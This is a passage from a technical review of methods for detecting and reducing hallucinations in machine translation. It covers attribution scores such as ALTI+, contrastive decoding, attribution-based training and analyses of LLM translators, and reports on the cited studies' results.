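A contrastive score near zero means that the source barely changed the word's probability. Like source contribution, this score may therefore fail to distinguish a hallucination (*upstairs*) from a correct word that is easy to guess (*gentlemen*). The standard score distinguishes these two, but it would not detect a hallucinated word to which the model gave a high probability.

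In high-resource languages, the contrastive score detected hallucinated words better than the standard one. This supports the idea that hallucinated words often depend little on the source, without relying on ALTI+'s assumptions about the network. Huang and colleagues report that the standard score did better across all languages. The contrastive score needs only the model's probabilities and a second pass with an empty source, so it is a low-compute alternative to ALTI+ for high-resource languages. However, an empty source is an unusual input, and the model may behave unpredictably on it.

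### Natural and perturbed translations

Dale and colleagues tested whether artificial hallucinations are a fair substitute for natural ones. They made NLLB hallucinate by multiplying the output of every cross-attention block by 0.3, which weakens the flow of information from the source. Annotators labelled the resulting translations by the same rules and found more errors than in the natural translations.

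ALTI+ detected hallucinations better than Seq-Logprob on the perturbed translations, but Seq-Logprob did better on the natural ones, where XNLI also overtook ALTIᵀ at detecting omissions. These differences remained when Dale and colleagues gave both sets the same number of each type of error for every translation direction and text source.

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Ferrando and colleagues, only the hallucinations had disturbed inputs, which alone may have changed the source contribution. Here every translation in the perturbed set had the same weakened cross-attention, so the disturbance alone cannot explain why ALTI+ was better at separating hallucinations from good translations. More likely, these hallucinations happened because too little source information reached the decoder, which is what ALTI+ measures. Its weaker results on natural translations suggest that some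 natural hallucinations have another cause. The model may receive enough information about an unusual source sentence and still fail to use it properly.

### Small samples and selection by the detectors

The scores for single directions are imprecise. At least 3% of the translations in every direction contain hallucinations, so a direction with 146 translations could have as few as five. An AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.12 with five hallucinations and about 0.06 with 20. The score of 0.36 for English–Russian may depend on a few sentences. Group averages are more reliable, and Seq-Logprob's lead in nine of ten high-resource directions is hard to explain by chance alone.

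The way candidates were selected creates a bias that is harder to correct. The German–English comparison probably favoured ALTI+, because the translations were selected partly with Seq-Logprob but not with ALTI+, so they included many of Seq-Logprob's false alarms. Dale and colleagues used both scores to select HalOmi's translations, which makes their comparison fairer and may partly explain why ALTI+ lost its lead.

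BLASER-QE and OTTAWA now have the advantage, since neither was used to choose the translations. BLASER-QE's lead in low-resource languages may therefore be smaller in practice. HalOmi records how each translation was selected, so researchers could repeat the comparison on the 747 chosen at random. But there are only about 40 or 50 of these per translation direction, and few of those in high-resource languages would be hallucinations.

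Dale and colleagues acknowledge that all the labels also come from one model's translations. Newer work covers more systems but does not necessarily use source contribution. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) compares eight systems from five model families on Sinhala–English, a pair that HalOmi lacks. It combines Seq-Logprob and LaBSE with a detector trained to label individual tokens. That detector reached an F1 of 0.84 on source sentences that were not in its training data. *HAT* (2026) is a large dataset of annotated hallucinations in translation. Testing ALTI+ on the translations from either work would require running the models that produced them.

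### Toxic words added by NLLB

A translation has added toxicity when it contains an offensive word with no offensive counterpart in the source. Costa-jussà and colleagues used ALTI+ to study the causes of added toxicity in 164 languages, with a larger NLLB model of 3.3 billion parameters. They searched the translations for entries from *No Language Left Behind*'s lists of toxic words.

The researchers expected offensive words to appear in translations for two reasons, hallucination and mistranslation. In one French translation of "I love being chubby", the model hallucinated a vulgar noun that corresponds to nothing in the source. In a Catalan translation, it turned *gangly* into a word for "bastard", which they classify as a mistranslation. The source contributed least to the French word, more to the Catalan one, and most to a correct translation.

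The difference was much smaller over the whole collection. Among words that translated a descriptor such as *disabled*, the mean source contribution was 0.401 for toxic words and 0.407 for the others. With 0.40 as the threshold, 45.6% of the toxic words had a high source contribution. Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that many of these were mistranslations and that the other toxic words may be linked to hallucination.

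These figures don't show how many toxic words were hallucinations and how many were mistranslations. The researchers did not have people label the words as either, and they chose the threshold partly because toxicity was high below it. Nearly half of the ordinary words would also count as likely hallucinations by this rule. The difference in median source contribution was statistically significant in 84% of the languages with toxic output, but with hundreds of thousands of sentences per language, even a tiny difference can be significant.

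Languages with a lower average source contribution did not have more added toxicity (correlation 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.18). The word lists used to flag toxicity were unreliable in some languages. Native speakers judged 59% of the flagged words in Simplified Chinese and 36% in Western Persian harmless in context, but less than 1% in five of the eight languages they checked.

Costa-jussà and colleagues had more success filtering the training data. They trained separate models for eight language pairs after removing sentence pairs in which the two sides contained different numbers of toxic words. This reduced toxic outputs from 2,320 to 247 for Spanish and from 1,167 to 129 for Basque, with little effect on translation quality. The method does not require knowing whether a toxic word was hallucinated or mistranslated, because a model trained on fewer toxic words is less likely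 to produce them for either reason.

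## Using contributions to repair translations

After a detector flags a hallucination, the reader still needs a translation. Researchers have tried three kinds of repair: choosing among alternative translations, changing how the model picks each word, and changing how the model learns.

### Choosing among candidates

Guerreiro and colleagues noticed that hallucinations are unstable. If their German–English model translates a sentence again with some of its neurons randomly switched off (a technique called dropout, which developers normally use only in training), a hallucination tends to change far more than other translations do. Some of the new versions may be acceptable, so they proposed a procedure now known as detect-then-rewrite:

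1. A detector flags a suspicious translation.
2. The model translates the sentence ten more times with dropout left on.
3. A scoring method ranks the ten candidates.
4. The best candidate replaces the flagged translation.

The best earlier version used Seq-Logprob to flag translations and COMET-QE to rank the candidates. Dale and colleagues tried ranking them with other scores, including the average source contribution from ALTI+. With ALTI+, a service can make the whole repair without a second model.

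They also compared ways of producing candidates, such as sampling words at random according to the model's probabilities and using search methods designed to give varied results. Dropout with ordinary beam search clearly worked best. Beam search extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps the most probable. Quality was still rising at ten candidates, so a service with enough computing power could generate more.

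For an automatic test, they took 150 sentences from each of four groups in the German–English collection and rewrote them all. The table gives the average COMET score of the chosen translations. Higher scores are better, and even acceptable translations in this collection often score below zero.

| Candidate chosen by | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Other errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
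| No rewriting | −1.23 | −0.97 | −0.59 | 0.27 |
| ALTI+ | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| COMET-QE | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| LaBSE | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.26 | 0.39 |

ALTI+ beats COMET-QE only when the original translation was fully detached from the source. If one candidate is about friendly staff and another is about the room, their source contributions will usually differ. Once all ten candidates are about the room, the score is much less useful for telling them apart. *The room was clean* and *The room was dirty* have identical source contributions up to and including the last word, because ALTI+ ignores which word the model chooses. A worse candidate could even get the highest score, since stopping early can raise the average source contribution.

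The measure partly determines how poorly ALTI+ ranks fair translations. COMET is closely related to COMET-QE and may favour the translations that COMET-QE selects. When Dale and colleagues scored the same translations with XNLI, ALTI+ scored higher than COMET-QE on the lesser errors (92 against 85) and slightly lower on the correct translations (91 against 93).

### The human evaluation

Dale and colleagues then had three annotators judge translations of 200 source sentences, without telling them which method produced each one. The annotators agreed moderately well (kappa 0.57), and the researchers counted ties as hallucinations.

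| Candidate chosen by | Correct | Other errors | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| ALTI+ | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| COMET-QE | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| LaBSE | 56% | 28% | 16% |

Every method cut hallucinations by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3. ALTI+ removed as many as COMET-QE and had a lower rate of correct translations, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). LaBSE was significantly better than ALTI+ on both measures.

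The evaluation did not include a candidate picked at random from the ten. Since hallucinations are unstable, translating again with dropout may remove many of them, so we can't tell how much the ranking added. The differences between the rankings, at most seven percentage points, are much smaller than the improvement they share.

The rates also depend on the choice of sentences. Dale and colleagues chose sentences from the German–English collection to imitate what a good detector would flag. According to the original labels, 55% of the translations were hallucinations, 25% had other errors and 20% were correct. In ordinary use, perhaps only one flagged translation in 20 would be a hallucination, and most of the others may already be correct.

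Across the four equal-sized groups, replacing translations raised the average COMET score by 0.49 when the replacements were chosen with ALTI+ and by 0.62 with LaBSE. If one flagged translation in 20 were fully detached and the other 19 correct, the average gain would be about 0.03 with ALTI+ and 0.17 with LaBSE. Most of the LaBSE gain would come from improving translations that were already correct, which ALTI+ does not do. ALTI+ source contribution is therefore a reasonable way to choose a replacement when the detector is precise or no good external model covers the language, but otherwise LaBSE is better.

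### Contrasting the model with a weakened copy

Instead of waiting for a bad translation and replacing it, a system can steer the model while it writes. Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch (2024), in *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models*, run the translation model (the "expert") alongside a copy that receives little or nothing from the encoder (the "amateur"). The amateur has to guess the next word mainly from the target prefix. A word that both find likely probably owes little to the source, so the method lowers its score:

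$$\text{CD}(i)=\log p_x(i)-\gamma\log p_a(i)$$

Here $p_x(i)$ and $p_a(i)$ are the probabilities that the expert and the amateur assign to word *i*, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The example below uses invented probabilities for continuations of *The room was*, with $\gamma$ = 0.5.

| Word | Expert | Amateur | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lovely* | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.46 |
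| *clean* | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| *sterile* | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1.15 |

The expert alone would have produced *lovely*. The contrast ranks *clean* above *lovely*, but it ranks *sterile* first because the amateur assigns that word almost no probability. A second rule prevents this by allowing only words whose expert probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest expert probability. With $\alpha$ = 0.15, the threshold is 0.06, which excludes *sterile*.

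Waldendorf and colleagues tested the method on M2M models with 418 million and 1.2 billion parameters in 21 directions. Sixteen paired English with Asturian, Bengali, Chinese, Occitan, Pashto, Persian, Swahili or Turkish, and five did not involve English. They used ALTI+ and the check for repeated phrases to find the sentences on which ordinary decoding hallucinated. The table gives average scores from a newer version of COMET, whose scores run up to about 100. It leaves out both directions between English and Pashto because translation into Pashto produced more hallucinations than all the other directions together.

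| Decoding | 418M, hallucinated | 418M, other | 1.2B, hallucinated | 1.2B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.4 | 77.4 | 54.4 | 80.8 |
| Contrastive, fixed penalty | 62.0 | 74.3 | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| Contrastive, variable penalty | 60.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 80.6 |

In these results, the amateur is a copy of the expert with its cross-attention weights multiplied by 0.01. Skipping cross-attention altogether worked about as well. Spreading the attention evenly over the source, which still lets information through, brought a much smaller gain (55.5 for the smaller model). Using the 418-million model as the amateur for the larger one did not improve hallucinated sentences with the fixed penalty (54.2). The repair therefore seems to depend on cutting the amateur off from the source, not just on contrasting the expert with a worse model.

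The cost falls on the other sentences, which are the great majority. With the fixed penalty, the smaller model lost about 4 BLEU points on average in low-resource directions and 6 in medium-resource ones. The variable penalty avoids most of this damage by shrinking when the expert is confident:

$$\gamma=1-\max_i p_x(i)^{\beta}$$

With the $\beta$ of 0.2 used here, $\gamma$ is 0.21 when the expert's most probable word has a probability of 0.3, but only 0.02 when it has a probability of 0.9. The penalty is therefore also weak when the expert is confident in a hallucination. Outside the Pashto directions, the number of detected hallucinations in the smaller model fell from 1,368 to 318 with the fixed penalty, but only to 718 with the variable one. In the larger model, it fell from 932 to 329 with the fixed penalty and to 682 with the variable one.

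These counts may overstate how well the method works because they rely partly on ALTI+. The contrast favours words that depend on the source, which could raise a translation's source contribution without making it correct. The COMET gain is better evidence, but the hallucinated sentences were selected partly for their low scores, so almost any second attempt would score higher on average.

The method also can't supply knowledge the expert lacks. Translation from English into Pashto still produced 1,111 detected hallucinations with the smaller model, down from 1,465. The repaired translations that Waldendorf and colleagues show still contain mistranslations. They recommend using the fixed penalty only for sentences a detector has flagged, and warning users that the first translation was a hallucination and the new one may contain errors.

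### Contrasting the source with a wrong one

Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, keep the model intact and change its input. If a translation is detached from its source, it should be about as likely given some other source. They therefore run the model on the real source *X* and on a random sentence *X′* from the same document, and search for the translation that minimises

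$$s(Y,X)=\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|}-\log\Big(p(y_i\mid y_{<i},X)-\lambda\,p(y_i\mid y_{<i},X')\Big)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ was 0.7. Suppose the three words above have the same probabilities under the wrong source as they did under the amateur. The difference inside the brackets is then 0.12 for *lovely*, 0.265 for *clean* and about 0.01 for *sterile*, so *clean* scores highest. Because the method subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms, an unlikely word gets a low score, and the method needs no second rule to exclude it.

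Contrasting with a random source does not discourage output in the wrong language. With M2M, the number of translations wrongly produced in English rose from 260 to 375 out of 57,684. Sennrich and colleagues therefore added a second contrast, which penalises words that are also likely when the target-language tag is replaced with the tag for English or the source language. With both contrasts, the number fell to 88.

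The tests covered 57 translation directions, mostly low-resource. In the table, "very poor" translations score below 10 on chrF2, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference. This group includes both hallucinations and output in the wrong language. The check for repeated phrases identified the oscillatory hallucinations.

| Decoding | M2M, very poor | M2M, oscillatory | SMaLL100, very poor | SMaLL100, oscillatory |
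|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% | 9.3% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Wrong source | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Wrong source and wrong language | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

Average quality also improved, by 1.7 chrF2 points for M2M and 1.3 for SMaLL100. The gains came from low-resource directions. Between English and German or French, where neither model produced a measurable share of very poor translations, quality fell by about half a point. The choice of random sentence hardly mattered, since repeating the M2M experiment three times gave almost identical averages.

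Waldendorf and colleagues compared the two methods on the smaller M2M model. Both raised the COMET score of hallucinated sentences by about 14 points. The weakened copy with a fixed penalty lowered the score of the other sentences by 3.1 points, while the wrong source left it practically unchanged (77.3 before, 77.5 after). The comparison is rough because the two sets of translations came from different software and the hallucination labels came from only one of them. It still favours the wrong source for a service that applies one method to every sentence.

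Both methods use the model's output probabilities, similar to the contrastive log-probability in *HalOmi*, rather than attribution scores. ALTI+ is used only to find and count hallucinations. The methods are relevant to source contribution because they are designed to favour words that depend on the source. They are practical because they need no training or second model, but the decoder has to compute at least one extra prediction for every word.

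### Adding attribution to the training objective

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) use attribution scores to train the model. Their Romanian–English model had learned from noisy data and often hallucinated. For example, it translated a Romanian sentence about a journalist who founded a periodical as a provision about Article 6 of a European directive.

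Their attribution method is Integrated Gradients. It moves from an empty input to the real one in small steps and combines the gradients along the way. Multiplying the result by the difference between the two inputs gives each token a score.

Tang and colleagues had no hallucination labels for their data, so they used human quality ratings. They treated 567 translations rated below 25 out of 100 as hallucinated and 3,134 rated above 85 as correct. In the hallucinated group, attribution was spread more widely over the source tokens, with an average entropy of 3.91 compared with 3.51 for correct translations. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.5, so the groups overlap considerably. Longer sentences also tend to have higher entropy, and they report no correction for length.

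They then continued training the model with an extra term that penalises high entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\lambda\,H\big[IG^{*}(X_{source})\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual training loss, which rewards the model for predicting the reference translation, *H* is the entropy, and $\lambda$ was 5. Full Integrated Gradients would take far too long during training, so $IG^{*}$ replaces the many small steps with one:

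$$IG^{*}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here *x* is the real input, *x′* is the empty input, and *F* is the model. For comparison, they continued training the same model for just as long with only the usual loss. The dataset has no reference translations, so they translated each English output back into Romanian with Google Translate and measured the back-translation's BLEU score against the original sentence.

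| Further training | All sentences | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 28.90 | 10.71 | 35.29 |
| With attribution term | 38.25 | 24.46 | 44.90 |

The score for hallucinated sentences more than doubled, with no measured loss of quality. But the sentences that the original model had translated correctly also gained 9.6 points, which is hard to explain by a reduction in hallucinations. The gain is also surprising because the new model leaves such translations essentially unchanged in the study's examples. The usual training loss may have damaged the comparison model, or the new model may have become more literal, which makes the original easier to recover by translating back. Text left in Romanian could also score well. Without references or human judgements, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

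The attribution term does not raise the source's total share. If two source tokens contribute 0.30 each, changing this to 0.55 and 0.05 lowers the entropy, but the total is still 0.60. Low entropy isn't always a good sign, since a few source tokens also dominated in the hallucinations that Xu and colleagues provoked. A model that used only the full stop at every step would minimise the attribution term while translating nothing. The usual loss should prevent this, since such a model could not predict the reference translations.

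### Whether more source contribution causes better translations

A higher source contribution often accompanies better translation, as in the models that Voita and colleagues trained on more data. But the relation is loose even in those models, since the source's contribution fell for a time during training before it rose, while translation presumably improved from the start.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021) tried to strengthen reliance on the source through training. Alongside normal translation, its models learned to write the translation in reverse order, or with some words and their source counterparts replaced at random. The target prefix does little to help predict the next word of such text, so the model has to use the source. Combining three such tasks improved translation between English and German, Hebrew or Vietnamese by 1.4 to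 1.9 BLEU points. Gains were larger on unfamiliar text. For example, BLEU rose from 3.0 to 13.2 on English–German computing texts. Hallucinations, identified by very low BLEU, also became clearly less common on unfamiliar text.

Relevance propagation showed a higher source contribution in all the models with extra tasks, but the measurements covered only 28 to 48 sentences per language pair. Even if the increase is real, it may not be the reason the translations improved. The extra tasks also gave the encoder more varied training, and a better encoder could raise both translation quality and source contribution.

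Making a model rely more on the source can reduce some hallucinations but increase others. A simultaneous translation system starts translating before the speaker has finished the sentence, so it often has to work from an incomplete source. *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2024) replaced some correct words in the target prefixes used for training with the model's own predictions, which made the prefixes less reliable. The models then relied more on the source, BLEU improved and the hallucination rate fell. Hallucinated words that depended mainly on the prefix became less common, but those that depended mainly on the source became more common.

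Changing a model's access to the source without retraining it gives stronger evidence about cause. *HalOmi* reports that NLLB made more errors when its cross-attention was weakened, so too little source information does cause bad translations. Contrastive decoding does the opposite by favouring words that depend on the source, and it helps most where ordinary decoding hallucinated. On other sentences, the weakened-copy method with a fixed penalty made translations worse. It still favoured words that depend on the source, but a good translation also needs the target prefix.

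These results suggest that raising source dependence helps when it was too low and can do harm otherwise. Contrastive decoding changes which words the model outputs, not how it combines the source and prefix, so the results do not show that raising the ALTI+ score itself would help. A more direct test would be to slightly scale up the cross-attention output of a trained model and check whether source contribution and translation quality both rise on sentences that previously produced hallucinations.

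## Applying the method when the translator is a large language model

Most large language models are decoder-only, with no encoder or cross-attention. They process the instruction, any example translations, the source sentence and their own output as one sequence. The source and the target prefix therefore pass through the same self-attention blocks, along with text that belongs to neither.

### Deciding which tokens count as the source

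A base model, which has learned only to continue text, usually translates better when its prompt includes a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). The table divides a prompt with one example into parts. The shares, which are invented, show how much each part influences the choice of *clean* after the model has written *The room was*.

| Part | Text | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Translate from German to English. | 0.05 |
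| Language labels | *German:* and *English:* | 0.10 |
| Example, source side | *Das Frühstück war kalt.* | 0.20 |
| Example, target side | *The breakfast was cold.* | 0.15 |
| Source sentence | *Das Zimmer war sauber.* | 0.30 |
| Target prefix | *The room was* | 0.20 |

The source contribution is 0.30 if only the source sentence counts as source, and 0.80 if everything before the output does. Comparing just the sentence with the prefix gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. The second definition could miss a hallucination. If the model left out the room and wrote *The breakfast was cold*, the source contribution could still be high, because the example in the prompt would count as source.

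The first definition avoids this, but its result depends on the rest of the prompt. If we removed the example and the other shares kept their proportions, the sentence's share would rise from 0.30 to 0.46. A threshold chosen for prompts with five examples is therefore likely to be wrong for prompts with none. The attention scores of Onyshchuk and colleagues, which describe how cross-attention spreads over the source, would also need a new definition.

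The calculation becomes simpler because each layer has one matrix, which divides a position's vector among its own token and all earlier ones. The matrices are multiplied as in an encoder. The residual connection counts toward the token the model has just read. When the model predicts *clean*, that token is *was*, which is part of the prefix, but when it predicts the first word of the translation, that token is the end of the label *English:*.

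Extra layers raise the source's total share in an encoder-decoder model, but in a large language model they tend to shift influence towards the start of the prompt, which may be an instruction or an example.

### What Llama-2 and Tower draw on

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI in this way to four models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama-2 is a general-purpose base model. Tower is Llama-2 after further training on 20 billion tokens, a third of them from parallel text (sentences with their translations). Tower-mono is Llama-2 after the same amount of further training without parallel text. TowerInstruct is Tower after fine-tuning on translation instructions.

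Each prompt had five examples, and the tests covered over 1,000 sentences in each direction for English-German and English-Russian. The researchers added up the contribution shares of the tokens in each part of the prompt, then averaged the totals over the output tokens.

In Tower, the source sentence made the largest contribution for most of the translation, followed by the examples in the order they appeared. The target prefix gained influence as it grew, and the source lost some influence near the end, as Voita and colleagues had found in an encoder-decoder model. Source contribution was also higher when translating into English than out of it, as in M2M. The examples had much more influence in Llama-2 than in Tower. Tower-mono behaved like Llama-2, so the parallel text probably made Tower less dependent on examples.

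Of the five examples, the first was assigned the largest contribution in over 95% of translations by the two models not trained on parallel data. If order made no difference, that figure would be 20%. The models may really rely more on the first example, but the calculation could also produce this pattern. Jin and colleagues found that rollout scores follow position in decoder-only models, and ALTI multiplies matrices with the same triangular shape.

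Zaranis and colleagues ran two checks on the preference for early examples. They put an instruction before the examples, and it contributed very little to the translation despite coming first. They also replaced the last example with a copy of the test sentence and its correct translation, which greatly weakened the preference, especially in Tower. Content clearly matters, but the first check doesn't rule out a bias towards early tokens, because an instruction is short and a part's contribution is the sum of its tokens' contributions.

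The same doubt applies to their finding that the source side of each example contributes more than its translation, since the source side always comes first. In English–German translation, the shares followed the order of the prompt exactly (first source, first translation, second source and so on). In German–English, every example's source side ranked above every example's translation. Position can't explain that ranking, but length might, since the German text may have had more tokens.

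### Hallucinations that copy an example

In one German–English case, Tower copied the first example's translation exactly. The source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of that example. Over the course of the output, the example's share rose steeply while the sentence's share fell. Llama-2 translated the same sentence correctly, and its shares looked normal.

A low source contribution at the start is not enough to identify such cases. For another sentence, both models began by relying mainly on the first example. Llama-2 then relied more on the source and translated correctly, while Tower relied on it even less and copied instead of translating. In some other correct translations, the source contribution also started low and later rose.

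To measure how well the method detects hallucinations, Zaranis and colleagues had a larger language model, Llama-3 70B, label fully detached hallucinations. They report AUROC for the three combinations of model and translation direction that had a reasonable number of cases.

| Model and direction | Hallucinations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tower, German–English | 11 | 0.97 |
| Tower, English–Russian | 10 | 0.89 |
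| Llama-2, English–Russian | 23 | 0.52 |

With so few cases, the usual approximation gives standard errors of about 0.03, 0.07 and 0.06. The gap between Tower and Llama-2 in English–Russian is too large to be chance, but the labels come from a language model and may contain mistakes.

The results seem to differ because Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of the examples in the prompt, while Llama-2's were not. Low source contribution detected translations that came from the wrong part of the prompt but did no better than guessing on other hallucinations. Comparing the output text with the examples would find exact copies with far less computation, and a prompt without examples can't cause this error. TowerInstruct, the model closest to what a translation service would use, produced only three fully detached hallucinations in about 4,300 translations, too few to test the method.

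Memory is also a serious obstacle. Zaranis and colleagues excluded sequences of more than 400 tokens because of the memory ALTI needs, and used only 7-billion-parameter models. If each token is paired with itself and every earlier token, a 400-token sequence has 80,200 pairs. Llama-2 7B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so storing one vector per pair means storing about 330 million numbers for each layer. A prompt with long examples or a whole document would need far more.

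Later attribution work has addressed other questions. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) studies individual attention heads in models that also take the surrounding text as input, including a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

*TPA* (2025) divides the probability of each output token among seven sources. Four are attention to the user's query, to retrieved documents, to earlier output and to the current token. The other three are the initial vector, the feed-forward networks and layer normalisation. TPA fills two gaps in ALTI by including the feed-forward networks and explaining a particular word. However, it divides each head's effect in proportion to raw attention weights, which can overstate the contribution of tokens with very short value vectors. The method is for answering questions from retrieved documents. A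 translation version could treat the source sentence as the document, but results from question answering would not show how well that version worked.

### How the errors differ

The hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues found in ChatGPT in 2023 were mostly output in the wrong language, overgeneration (text beyond the translation) and failed attempts to translate. The researchers could not rule out that ChatGPT's training data included their test sentences.

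In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe more recent errors from their work at the translation company Language Weaver. The expectations below are based on how ALTI works and on these examples, not on measurements.

**Wrong-language output** should not be expected to show low source contribution, because a model still has to use the source to translate it faithfully into French instead of Italian, or to copy it. The language label or instruction might contribute unusually little, but it contributes little even to a correct translation, so this would be a weak signal.

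Models refused to translate vulgar or threatening language and text they treated as copyrighted. A refusal contains no translation, but the source's content triggers it, so the source's share of the contribution could be normal when the refusal begins. The rest is a stock apology that the model can continue from its own first words, so the source's average share may still be low. Searching for common refusal phrases would be simpler and more reliable than measuring contributions.

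A large language model may add text that isn't part of the translation, such as an opening "Certainly!" or a note on its choices. When asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, one model explained that a fraction needs no translation. Introductory phrases should have a low source contribution because they depend mainly on the instruction and the prefix, but a note about the source may have a higher one. If an accurate translation surrounds the extra text, the sentence average will hide much of the drop in source contribution.

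Low source contribution may not reveal small additions to a translation. For example, a Dutch translation of a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea, which the source did not. The model probably inferred the country from the words about missiles, so the added name could have a high source contribution.

When a model gets stuck repeating a phrase, it copies its own output, which may lower the source contribution. But ALTI+ was mediocre at detecting repetition in the German–English collection, and counting repeated phrases is simpler.

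*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a substantial number of the hallucinated translations from language models were still oscillatory, or repetitive. It also found that of the 2,178 source sentences that caused hallucinations in English–Chinese translation, only 5 to 19 also did so in any one other target language. For English–Czech, the overlap was 3 to 17 of 202 sentences.

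A difficult source sentence alone therefore does not explain most of these hallucinations. The combination of sentence and target language also matters, which is another reason to set thresholds separately for each translation direction. The counts come from collections of hallucinated translations, so they do not show how often a model hallucinates.

Vasileva and Sim found 54 overgenerations among 4,901 translations from the 2024 WMT evaluation, a yearly comparison of translation systems. These figures don't show how often overgeneration occurs either, because the set combined translations with very low human scores, which they checked by hand, and translations with perfect scores. To estimate a rate, researchers would need human labels on a random sample.

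### Looking for unaligned words

Vasileva and Sim took the idea for CheckAlign, one of their detectors, partly from ALTI+'s cross-attention contributions and partly from the optimal-transport detector. During evaluation they have only the source and the translation, so they use a separate word aligner in place of the model's internal contributions. The aligner links words in the two sentences that have similar vectors, and CheckAlign flags any run of two or more translated words without a link. CheckAlign is therefore an external detector. It checks whether the texts correspond, as OTTAWA does, but doesn't measure what the model used to produce the translation.

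They compared it with their company's quality estimator, a version of XLM-R with extra training on artificial overgenerations. The table gives precision and recall.

| Test set | Quality estimator | CheckAlign |
|---|---|---|
| WMT 2024 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| Internal development examples | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| Automatic post-editing | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Small additions, English–Italian | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 |

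CheckAlign's perfect recall on the WMT set is less impressive than it looks, because the set contrasts some of the worst translations with the best and leaves out the mediocre ones that are hardest to classify. Also, most of the set's overgenerations were refusals or explanations, which are easy to recognise.

The last row is closer to the hard cases. CheckAlign found 17 of 22 small additions. The other five were too short, such as a single word describing a sea view as "breathtaking". It also flagged 59 acceptable translations. Many of these false alarms came from aligner errors, such as failing to match *get* with a three-word Italian expression.

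Three of the 59 were explicitations, where a translator spells out something the reader may not know. In newer output, Vasileva and Sim found "NSW" expanded to "New South Wales", and "Al's" translated as "Al's shop". These are good translations, but an aligner can easily treat them like the reference to North Korea. Source contribution may not distinguish them from it either, since in both cases the model could have derived the extra words from the source.

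They also tested both detectors on 380 hallucinations from the German–English collection. CheckAlign found 61% of them and the quality estimator found 25%. The sentence about friendly staff appeared 104 times because the translation model kept producing it, though Vasileva and Sim suspected from the repetition that the data were synthetic.

### Combining attention heads with token uncertainty

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, introduce an internal detector called RAUQ, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025. They noticed that certain heads normally pay a lot of attention to the token just before the current one, but much less when the model makes a mistake. In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous output token. It then computes a confidence for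 each token:

$$c_i=\alpha\,p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the token, $a_i$ is the chosen head's attention to the previous token, and $c_{i-1}$ is the previous token's confidence. The first token's confidence is its probability. For base models, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Suppose the model writes *upstairs* with a probability of 0.9 after a token with a confidence of 0.5. If the attention is 0.8, the new confidence is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. If the attention drops to 0.1, the confidence is 0.22, although the probability is the same.

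The layer's uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of these confidences, and the final score is the highest uncertainty among the middle layers. RAUQ needs no labelled data and added about 0.3% to the running time.

RAUQ does not measure source contribution. It treats *weaker* attention to the target prefix as a warning sign, while the low source contribution hypothesis associates hallucination with stronger influence from the prefix. The two don't contradict each other, because one head's attention to one token is a poor measure of the prefix's total share of influence. But RAUQ's success is not evidence for the hypothesis.

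The translation tests used 2,000 French–English and 2,000 German–English sentences, and the prompts contained no examples. Vazhentsev and colleagues counted a translation as good if its COMET score exceeded 0.85, so the results concern poor translations in general, most of which are probably not hallucinations. The table averages AUROC over four base models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. Perplexity ranks outputs exactly as Seq-Logprob does.

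| Task | Perplexity | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Question answering | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Summarisation | 0.71 | 0.70 |

RAUQ beat perplexity on translation in all four models, but by at most 0.023. Vazhentsev and colleagues mainly report a different measure, the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves when a system discards its most uncertain outputs. Random discarding scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. On translation, RAUQ averaged 0.46 by this measure and perplexity averaged 0.41. In GPT-OSS 20B, an instruction-tuned model, a plain average of token entropy did slightly better than RAUQ on translation (0.532 against 0.525).

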